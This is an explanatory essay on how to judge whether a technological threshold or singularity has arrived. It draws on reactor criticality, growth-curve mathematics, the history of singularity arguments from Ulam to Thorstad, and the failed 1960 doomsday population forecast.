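# How to tell when a technological transition has happened: thresholds, phase changes and the singularity

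## What is a threshold, a phase change or a singularity?

A technological transition is a lasting change in what a technology can do, how widely people use it, or how it affects the economy. Writers often say that a technology has crossed a threshold, meaning that some quantity has reached the value at which a specified change occurs, or at which people agree that it has occurred. "Phase change" and "singularity" are stronger claims of the same kind. A phase change is an abrupt change in the state of a whole system, as when water freezes. A technological singularity is a proposed transition in which technological progress amplifies itself, becomes unpredictable, or both. Since 2025, several heads of AI companies have said that the singularity has begun.

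Nobody can check a claim that a threshold has been crossed without knowing which kind of threshold the speaker means. The word can mean four things: an abrupt change of state, the point at which a process begins to sustain itself, a line that people draw on a smooth scale, or a point of no return. Each requires different observations, and a system can cross one while the others are far off or do not exist.

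### Abrupt changes of state

Water at ordinary pressure changes only a little as it cools from 20°C to 1°C, but at 0°C it becomes ice, which is rigid and takes up more room. Temperature is the control variable, the quantity that an experimenter turns up or down. Rigidity is what physicists call the order parameter, a property whose value distinguishes one phase from another. *Lecture 9* of a Harvard course on statistical mechanics (Schwartz, 2019) defines a phase as a state of matter whose properties vary smoothly, so a phase transition is the point where they stop varying smoothly.

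Temperature is a poor guide to whether water has changed state. By Schwartz's figures, a mole of water (18 grams) must lose 6.0 kilojoules to freeze, and its temperature stays constant while it does. Losing the same energy would cool liquid water by about 80 degrees. The critical value also depends on other conditions; for example, water boils about three degrees lower at an altitude of 1,000 metres than at sea level. Undisturbed water can also stay liquid below its freezing point, so it can pass the critical value without changing state.

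Applied to technology, "phase change" is mostly a loose comparison. Using the term strictly would require naming the control variable and the order parameter, then observing the order parameter jump while the control variable hardly changed. The jump must also appear on a scale chosen beforehand, because a steady process can look sudden to the people watching it. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an example sketched by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Machine ability rises in a straight line from a very low level, but people notice differences in ability far better near the human level than below it, so they would see a long flat stretch and then a leap.

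### Feedback thresholds and the first reactor

A feedback threshold is the point at which a process begins to sustain or amplify itself. The nuclear chain reaction is the clearest example. A neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, and the reaction sustains itself once k reaches 1. Over n generations, the number of neutrons is multiplied by k^n. If k is 0.99, 37% of the starting number remain after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000. If k is 1.01, the starting number is multiplied by 2.7 after 100 generations and by about 21,000 after 1,000.

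The long-run outcome of the process changes as k passes 1, but nothing jumps at that point. This makes the crossing harder to see than the freezing of water but easier to predict. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and below the threshold each one starts a chain that dies out after a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. That sum is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. The neutron level in an assembly just below the threshold therefore settles on a plateau, which rises without limit as k approaches 1. Anyone who measures the plateaus can work out where the threshold lies before reaching it.

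Enrico Fermi's group tracked how close Chicago Pile-1 was to a self-sustaining chain reaction while they were building it. The pile was a stack of graphite and uranium, built under the stands of a university stadium in the autumn of 1942. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the method. Every night the group left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the unfinished pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Even if the material had a reproduction factor of exactly 1, meaning that each neutron produced one new neutron on average, the reading would rise in proportion to the square of the pile's radius. Fermi therefore divided the squared radius by the reading. This ratio would stay constant if the factor were 1, but would fall towards zero as the pile approached the point where the reaction could sustain itself.

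| Layers in place | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Squared radius divided by reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady value | – |

The ratios were on course to reach zero at about the 56th layer. The group stopped at the 57th, using strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to hold the reaction down. The original design had been larger. Smyth noted in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, that the success of a partly built pile showed that earlier estimates of the multiplication factor had been too low. Readings from the growing pile gave a forecast accurate to about a layer, after the forecast from theory and small experiments had been somewhat off.

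The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a booklet based largely on interviews with those present, describes the test of 2 December 1942. George Weil drew the last control rod out in steps. After each step the pen that recorded neutron intensity climbed and then levelled off, and Fermi said in advance where it would stop. In the afternoon he ordered the rod out another foot and predicted that this time the trace would keep climbing. Over the next few minutes he repeatedly calculated the rate of rise on his slide rule and found that it stayed constant. "The curve is exponential," he announced. The booklet's main text gives 3:25 p.m. as the time of the decisive withdrawal, while a footnote gives 3:36 as the accepted official time, so the time of the crossing is uncertain by eleven minutes even though physicists recorded it on paper.

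With all the cadmium out, the multiplication factor was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. Closer to the threshold, the intensity changed more slowly. Fermi reported that with a control rod one centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to show its trend, so ten minutes of observation could not have shown whether the reaction would grow or level off. The Nuclear Museum gives the output as only half a watt. Evidence for a feedback threshold therefore has to come from the growth rate, or from the multiplication factor behind it, since the output at the crossing may be negligible.

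### Conventional thresholds and points of no return

Many thresholds don't mark any change in the system. The age of legal adulthood is one example, since nothing happens to a person overnight at eighteen. Another comes from physics, where the boundary between liquid and gas ends at a certain pressure and temperature. Schwartz points out that a liquid can be taken around this end point and become a gas without any abrupt change. The substance only becomes easier to compress, so the exact point at which we start calling it a gas is our choice.

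A conventional threshold can still matter a great deal. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) compared two periods of the Internet's growth. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, and the consequences were far larger. A computer network begins to alter ordinary life at some size between the two, but the growth curve looks the same there as elsewhere. Showing that a technology has crossed such a threshold requires a definition and a measurement. The definition needs to come first, or people can move the threshold to wherever the technology happens to be.

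A transition has passed a point of no return if it can no longer be reversed. The usual comparison is with the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from inside which nothing can escape. Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), describes an object's approach to it as steady and knowable, up to a point beyond which nobody outside can learn its fate. Self-sustaining growth and abrupt change can both be reversible. The intensity of the reaction in Chicago Pile-1 fell at once when the safety rods went in, and ice melts again when the room warms up. A claim that a technological change is irreversible therefore needs its own evidence. It would be supported if people removed the cause, or tried to, and the new state persisted, but such evidence is hard to get because people may never try.

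### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-curve growth

Much of the argument about a singularity turns on the shape of a growth curve. Let x be the size of something that grows according to

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

where a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, a·x^b. If b is 0 the rate is always a, and the growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If b is above 0 the rate rises with size, and the growth is hyperbolic. To solve the equation in that case, put everything that contains x on one side, as x^(−1−b) dx = a dt, and integrate from the starting size x0 at time 0:

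x^(−b) = x0^(−b) − a·b·t

The right-hand side falls steadily with time and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·b·x0^b). At that time x^(−b) is zero, so x is infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. When b is 0, growth is exponential and x never becomes infinite, so the formula gives no such date.

With x0 = 1, a = 0.02 per year and b = 0.5, the date is year 100. The first doubling takes 29 years, the next 21, then 15, then 10. Each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. Exponential growth at 2% per year doubles x every 35 years. An S-curve, or logistic curve, begins like the exponential, but its growth rate shrinks as it nears a ceiling. The one below follows dx/dt = 0.02·x·(1 − x/100), with a ceiling of 100.

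| Year | 2% exponential | Hyperbola, b = 0.5 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 99 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 55 | no value | 36 |
| 300 | 403 | no value | 80 |

Hyperbolic growth has a precedent in world population, which took 123 years to go from one billion to two and only 47 to go from two to four, according to the dates in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). Johansen and Sornette consider a mechanism in which technology raises the number of people the Earth can support, and a larger population comes with more technology. The growth rate then peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970 and fell. Even while growth follows such a curve, the curve's end date is hard to estimate. In the example above, changing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the date from year 100 to year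 125, and Johansen and Sornette found that curves ending in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the later acceleration of population.

No real quantity becomes infinite, and researchers disagree about how to interpret an equation in which one does. Sandberg cites growth theorists who restrict their models to b = 0 (φ = 1 in their notation, where φ is 1 + b), partly because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He answers that a model may describe present and near-future growth well and fail only later, when something it leaves out becomes dominant. Johansen and Sornette read the infinity as a warning of a change of regime. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a growth formula that diverges at a finite date if time is continuous, but the same model never diverges if time advances in separate steps. The blow-up date is therefore a poor forecast of an event, but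 researchers can test whether the proportional growth rate has been rising with size, and for how long.

The reactor's multiplication factor was fixed at 1.0006, so the reaction sustained itself and grew exponentially. Its growth would have been hyperbolic only if the factor had risen as the neutrons multiplied. Showing that a process feeds itself, in AI research or anywhere else, therefore does not prove that it is heading for a singularity in the mathematical sense.

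### Why an exponential has no "knee"

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* describes exponential growth as almost unnoticeable at first and explosive beyond "the knee of the curve". *Singularity is near* (2005), a blog post about the book, objects that an exponential has no knee, because it is scale-free. Because e^(a(t+s)) = e^(as)·e^(at), moving s years along the curve has the same effect as multiplying its height by a constant, so every stretch is an enlarged copy of any earlier stretch of the same length.

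The bend that people see in an exponential curve depends on where the chart ends. A 2% exponential reaches a tenth of its final height 115 years before the right-hand edge, so it seems to take off around year 185 on a chart that ends in year 300, and around year 485 on one that ends in year 600. Kelly concluded that a singularity read off such a chart will always seem to be near. Kurzweil replied by granting that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and basing his case on the consequences of reaching high levels, which is a case for a conventional threshold. A hyperbola has no take-off date either. Its growth rate rises all the time, as *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) points out, and no particular year separates the slow part from the fast part.

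The early part of an S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. In the table, the two differ by about 5% at year 90 and by a factor of five at year 300. In general, the percentage by which an S-curve falls below its original exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the gap is therefore 5%, which ordinary measurement error can hide. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, the forecaster Theodore Modis (2011) holds that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and that whatever people call the knee occurs at or below about 13% of the ceiling. That would give "knee" a meaning, but only someone who already knew the ceiling could use it.

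The choice of curve can reverse a forecast. Modis (2012) noted that if historical milestones followed an exponential, 2025 alone should bring more of them than the whole twentieth century, but if they followed an S-curve, the pace of change was about to decline. An S-curve does have one date that does not depend on how it is charted, the midpoint, when annual growth peaks. Observers can confirm that date only after growth has started to slow.

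### What "singularity" can refer to

Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and finds three main groups among them: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines that design better ones still. He also lists infinite progress, but notes that few people, if any, think it plausible. Kurzweil also rejected infinity as the point of the metaphor, and compared the singularity to an event horizon, past which it is hard to see.

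These meanings need different evidence. An intelligence explosion implies a feedback threshold, so the test is whether the equivalent of a multiplication factor exceeds 1. Accelerating change, which in Sandberg's list includes both exponential and faster-than-exponential growth, requires a proportional growth rate that stays constant or rises, and it need not involve a threshold. A prediction horizon concerns what forecasters can foresee, so the natural test is whether their forecasts get worse. Since one of these could be true without the others, we can't tell what would refute a claim that the singularity has begun unless we know which meaning is intended.

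### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Evidence also differs in timing. A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the transition, a coincident indicator changes at the same time, and a lagging indicator changes only afterward. At Chicago, the falling ratio from the foil readings was a leading indicator, and the steady rate of rise on the afternoon of the test was a coincident one. Electricity from reactors, which came years later, was a lagging one.

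An early signal may reflect people's expectations of a transition rather than progress towards it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy booklet, the US Army was negotiating with the chemical company DuPont before the pile had worked. They were discussing a plant based on the same principles, later built at Hanford for $350 million. Because the negotiations reflected what the project's leaders expected of the pile, they would have looked the same in November 1942 even if it had gone on to fail, whereas the foil readings would have been different.

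The nuclear reactor also shows why one invention can have several transition dates. It crossed a capability threshold in 1942, when a reactor first sustained a chain reaction. Reactors began supplying public electricity in 1954, when the plant at Obninsk in the Soviet Union fed power into a grid. Their economic weight grew later, and they passed a tenth of the world's electricity only in the early 1980s. The 1942 date marks a feedback threshold that instruments recorded, while the one-tenth threshold is a convention, and choosing one per cent instead would give an earlier date.

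## Where did the idea of a technological singularity come from?

"Singularity" acquired its different meanings over about half a century, as successive writers used the word for different claims. Later writers usually trace the term to one sentence in an obituary.

### Von Neumann and Ulam

In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a pioneer of computing and game theory, about how fast technology was advancing and how much it was changing the way people lived. Ulam wrote that these changes seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

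In this sentence, Ulam gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines. It is also unclear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity." The novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, credited von Neumann with it, but Ulam wrote only that their conversation "centered on" the subject, so the phrase may be Ulam's own summary. Vinge added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

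In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. For example, e^(1/z) goes to infinity as z approaches 0 through the positive numbers, but to zero as z approaches 0 through the negative ones. At a simpler kind of singularity, called a pole, the function grows to infinity, as 1/z does when z approaches 0. Ulam may have used "essential singularity" loosely, but its technical meaning fits a breakdown of prediction better than infinite progress. On the next page he compared von Neumann's political forecasting to "analytic continuation", which extends a function beyond the region where it is known but cannot extend it to include an essential singularity.

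### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The famous version of the argument came from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Many writers date that paper to 1965, and Good had finished it by May 1964, according to the footnote that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes. With one step that he left implicit, the argument runs:

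1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

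Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He did not think he could guess what principles the designers of later machines would devise, so his version of the idea already included a limit on prediction.

The first three steps follow almost by definition. The small gap is that a machine able to design better machines than people can might not be able to design one better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replies that people designed the first such machine, so if it is better at design than they are, it can improve on their work, including itself.

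The weak point is step 4, because "better" says nothing about how much better. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 rises for ever and never passes 2. Suppose that the best human scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, that the first ultraintelligent machine scores 110, and that each later gain is k times the gain before it. (A machine that "far surpasses" people would score more than 110, but the starting point does not affect the argument.)

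| k | Score after 10 machines | Score after 50 machines | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 165 | 199 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 196 | 495 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 200 | 600 | none |
| 1.1 | 259 | 11,739 | none |

In every row, each machine designs a better one, but only the last row looks like an explosion. The number k works much like the multiplication factor in a reactor. It stays at 1 or above only if each gain in intelligence raises designing ability by at least as much as it raises the difficulty of the next gain. Good gave no reason to expect this, and his premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". A process with k just below 1 can still go a long way before it stalls, though, and after ten machines an observer could hardly tell a k of 0.99 from a k of 1.

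### Vinge's limit on prediction

By Chalmers's account, Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. Ulam's sentence had already been in print for 25 years, but Vinge added a cause. His article, in the magazine *Omni*, predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a kind of singularity, and the world would pass beyond human understanding.

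Vinge's 1993 essay named four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers could achieve it, or large networks could achieve it together with their users. People could also connect so closely to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain directly. Vinge called superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, technical progress would only produce a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.

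Vinge supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, because each solution has to be tried out in the world. Humans can try solutions out in their heads, thousands of times faster. He expected that minds able to do this even faster would be about as far ahead of us as we are of other animals, and he concluded that our existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

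Two kinds of superhuman mind could satisfy Vernor Vinge's definition. Weak superhumanity, as he called it, is a mind of human quality running much faster. Strong superhumanity is a mind of a better kind, which speed alone would not produce. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The distinction affects what evidence could show, because people could detect higher speed with a clock but would have trouble recognising a better kind of thought that they could not follow.

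In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the word from mathematics, where it can mean a place where some regularity is lost, without anything necessarily becoming infinite. He also distinguished a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might disagree about. Disagreement about whether the singularity has started therefore can't settle whether a soft takeoff is under way, since we would expect people to disagree in either case.

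### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil based his idea of the singularity on trends. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* argued that progress is exponential because each generation of technology provides the tools to make the next. In his account, any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new one replaces it and the overall trend continues. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

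Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. Such a curve eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date, so it has no mathematical singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth that is faster than exponential but always finite as an important and neglected possibility.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and predicted it for 2045. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept the date and described the event as a merger with machines that expands human intelligence millions of times over. The forum LessWrong's entry on the subject lists the kinds of trend that such projections use: internet speed, gene sequencing, the resolution of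 brain scans, and Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, doubted that progress was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived through the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% between her birth and her death in the 1960s. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought his own lifetime had brought much less change, apart from information technology. One man's list of inventions cannot measure the pace of change, but it shows how much the answer depends on what one counts. Nordmann had a stronger objection about Moore's law, which chip makers adopted as their plan and spent heavily to keep to, so its smoothness partly reflects their efforts. A field without such a plan may not follow a similar curve.

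### Three schools and their conflicts

Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, whose core claim is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than people imagine. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. The core claim of Good's intelligence explosion school is that intelligence can be used to increase intelligence. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on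 average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that progress rapidly produces superintelligence.

Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. Vinge's view is that no human can foresee what such minds will do, and Good's is that progress would no longer follow the old curve, because machines would be doing the research at machine speed.

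Extrapolating *to* a singularity is easier to defend than extrapolating past it. Vinge used the trend in computer hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and claimed to know little about what came afterwards. Even that estimate works only if AI does not speed up research much before it reaches the human level. Otherwise, superhuman intelligence would arrive earlier than the trend implies. Kurzweil's forecast is harder to defend because it extends past human-level AI. In his 2005 book, he dated the singularity to 2045 and, according to Chalmers, expected human-level AI by 2030. Good and Vinge would expect the old trends to fail in the fifteen years between those dates.

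The strong claim about prediction is also open to doubt. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a weak player can be confident that Deep Blue will beat him even if he can't foresee any of its moves. The outcome can be easy to predict even when a superior intelligence's moves are not, provided that the observer knows its goal. This favours Vinge's core claim over the claim that prediction becomes impossible.

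### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers restated Good's argument in a form that shows what an opponent has to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
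2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, and deliberate prevention. One of Chalmers's arguments for premise 1 is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers requires an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems (Muehlhauser, 2012).

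Premise 3 is Good's step 4. It assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers made this assumption explicit and called it the proportionality thesis. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, k is 1.1 and the scores are those in the bottom row of the table above.

Even this gives exponential growth per generation, and a generation might take a decade. Chalmers therefore separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument he credited to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take four years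 in total. Chalmers accepted that physical limits rule this out in practice.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero, and concludes that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Real generations include delays that greater intelligence can shorten only to a limited extent. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides Good's loop into improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, mainly the time to train a new model, while the production loop includes the time to build new factories.

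### Thorstad's objection and the replies

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) objected to the proportionality thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers had defended the thesis by pointing out that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average human could design nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He added that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but still unable to design a computer.

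Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, and Moore's law held only because companies put in vastly more people and money. He argued that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the research problems rather than the researchers.

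He added that one bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be reduced, eliminating the rest makes the program only ten times faster. He also cited evidence that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Vinge had similarly suggested in 2005 that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of that of hardware.

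The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks because the chess rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises steadily. Whether returns diminish therefore depends partly on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Muehlhauser defines intelligence as an agent's capacity to achieve its preferences efficiently across many domains, which clarifies the idea but doesn't provide a unit of measurement. Thorstad challenged defenders of the hypothesis to produce a relevant measure that rises exponentially.

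In his semiconductor figures, however, transistor counts kept doubling for four decades while research productivity fell, because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. Research effort would also grow in an intelligence explosion, since people could run many copies of each improved machine as researchers. Diminishing returns would then slow the process but might not stop it. The outcome would depend on whether effort grew faster than difficulty, and for how long.

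*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* offers a more modest defence. It concedes to the philosophical critics that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that affect safety. The table's row for k = 0.99 is an example, since growth eventually stops, but only at eleven times the best human score. Thorstad concludes that the singularity hypothesis is so ambitious that it deserves little confidence without strong evidence, though he does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. Good's reasoning alone does not provide that evidence, in his view.

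### What would count as arrival

In a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. If human researchers built a superintelligence without much help from earlier machines, that would not meet his definition, though Vinge would still count it as a singularity. The table gives the observation that would satisfy each version of the idea. Where an author named no test, the table gives the closest one that fits the claim.

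| Version | Central claim | Observation that would count as arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported | Accelerating progress ends human affairs as people know them | Familiar institutions and ways of life give way to others, with technology as the cause |
| Good | Machines design better machines, which design better ones still | A machine beats the best human designers, and the gains from one machine to the next do not shrink |
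| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence makes old models useless | A mind more intelligent than any human exists, by any of the four routes, and forecasting methods that used to work begin to fail |
| Kurzweil | Exponential trends lead to an irreversible transformation of human life | The trends hold up to a level named in advance, and people multiply their intelligence by merging with machines |
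| Chalmers, core sense | Successive generations of AI lead to superintelligence | AI systems that earlier AI systems designed exceed the best human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse |
| Chalmers, strict sense | Speed and intelligence become infinite | No measurement could show this; the nearest sign is a doubling time that keeps getting shorter |

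## How accurate have dated singularity predictions been?

Several of the dates that writers gave for a singularity have passed. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century failed, but he gave only better-than-even odds, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. Later forecasts are easier to check because they included a formula, a range of years or a long list of separate statements.

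### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

The most precise date came from a study of population rather than computing. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. Humans can communicate and cooperate, so the three researchers supposed that a larger population would be better at overcoming hazards and would therefore grow at a faster rate. They wrote the growth rate per person as a0·N^(1/k), where N is the population and a0 and k are constants. The whole population then grows according to

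dN/dt = a0·N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with b = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(T − t)^k

where t is the date, K is a constant and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. The best fit gave T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. Because k is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time falls by half.

The 0.87 in T corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, so the choice of day was probably a joke. The stated margin of error runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

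The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%. Von Foerster and his students argued that their forecast was fairly safe because it extended two thousand years of data by only 4%. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. The extension was short in years, but it covered nearly all the growth on the curve, because the population in 1958 was still under three billion. When they extended the curve backwards, it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

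The table compares the published formula's population figures with United Nations estimates, in billions of people. The last column gives the annual growth rate the formula implies, k/(T − t).

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
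| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% |

The formula predicted world population well for three decades, though if anything its estimates were too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the real population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994. The difference is small enough to come from the choice of population estimates.

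After that the formula failed quickly. Its figure for 2020 is more than three times too high. Even with T at the late end of its stated error and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion for 2020. The 5.5-year error allowed for uncertainty about when the curve ended, but not for the possibility that population would stop following that kind of curve.

Critics attacked the forecast from the start. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable. It did prove unreliable, but this took about thirty years to show in the population totals. Demographers also objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. They were right, but the formula's doubling time doesn't drop below nine months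 until 2025, so the objection ruled out an infinite population without showing that the formula would fail before then.

The growth rate showed much earlier that the forecast was failing. The formula implied that it would rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* says the rate actually peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, while Johansen and Sornette put the peak at 2.1% in 1970. Either way, the rate started falling more than twenty years before the total dropped below the curve, and throughout that period the forecast would have looked successful to anyone who compared only the totals.

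### What broke the fit

The population boom owed more to falling death rates than to rising birth rates. Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) cites the demographer Dean Spears, who explains that better health care and nutrition let many more children survive. Death rates could not keep falling at the same pace, and families then began to have fewer children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen similarly said that von Foerster's analysis was right just as it stopped applying.

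In the essay *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the change as the cancellation of a singularity. The feedback between population and technology weakened once rising prosperity stopped speeding up population growth. Technology kept advancing, but it no longer increased the number of potential inventors at an accelerating rate.

*Science* published a new essay on the forecast, by the economist Javier Birchenall, in October 2026. Birchenall found that the predicted singularity had not come close to happening, Südostschweiz (2026) reports. But according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he noted that the old model had beaten conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In his view, von Foerster's mistake was to treat the population patterns of his own time as permanent. Someone in 200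 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have made a similar mistake and expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

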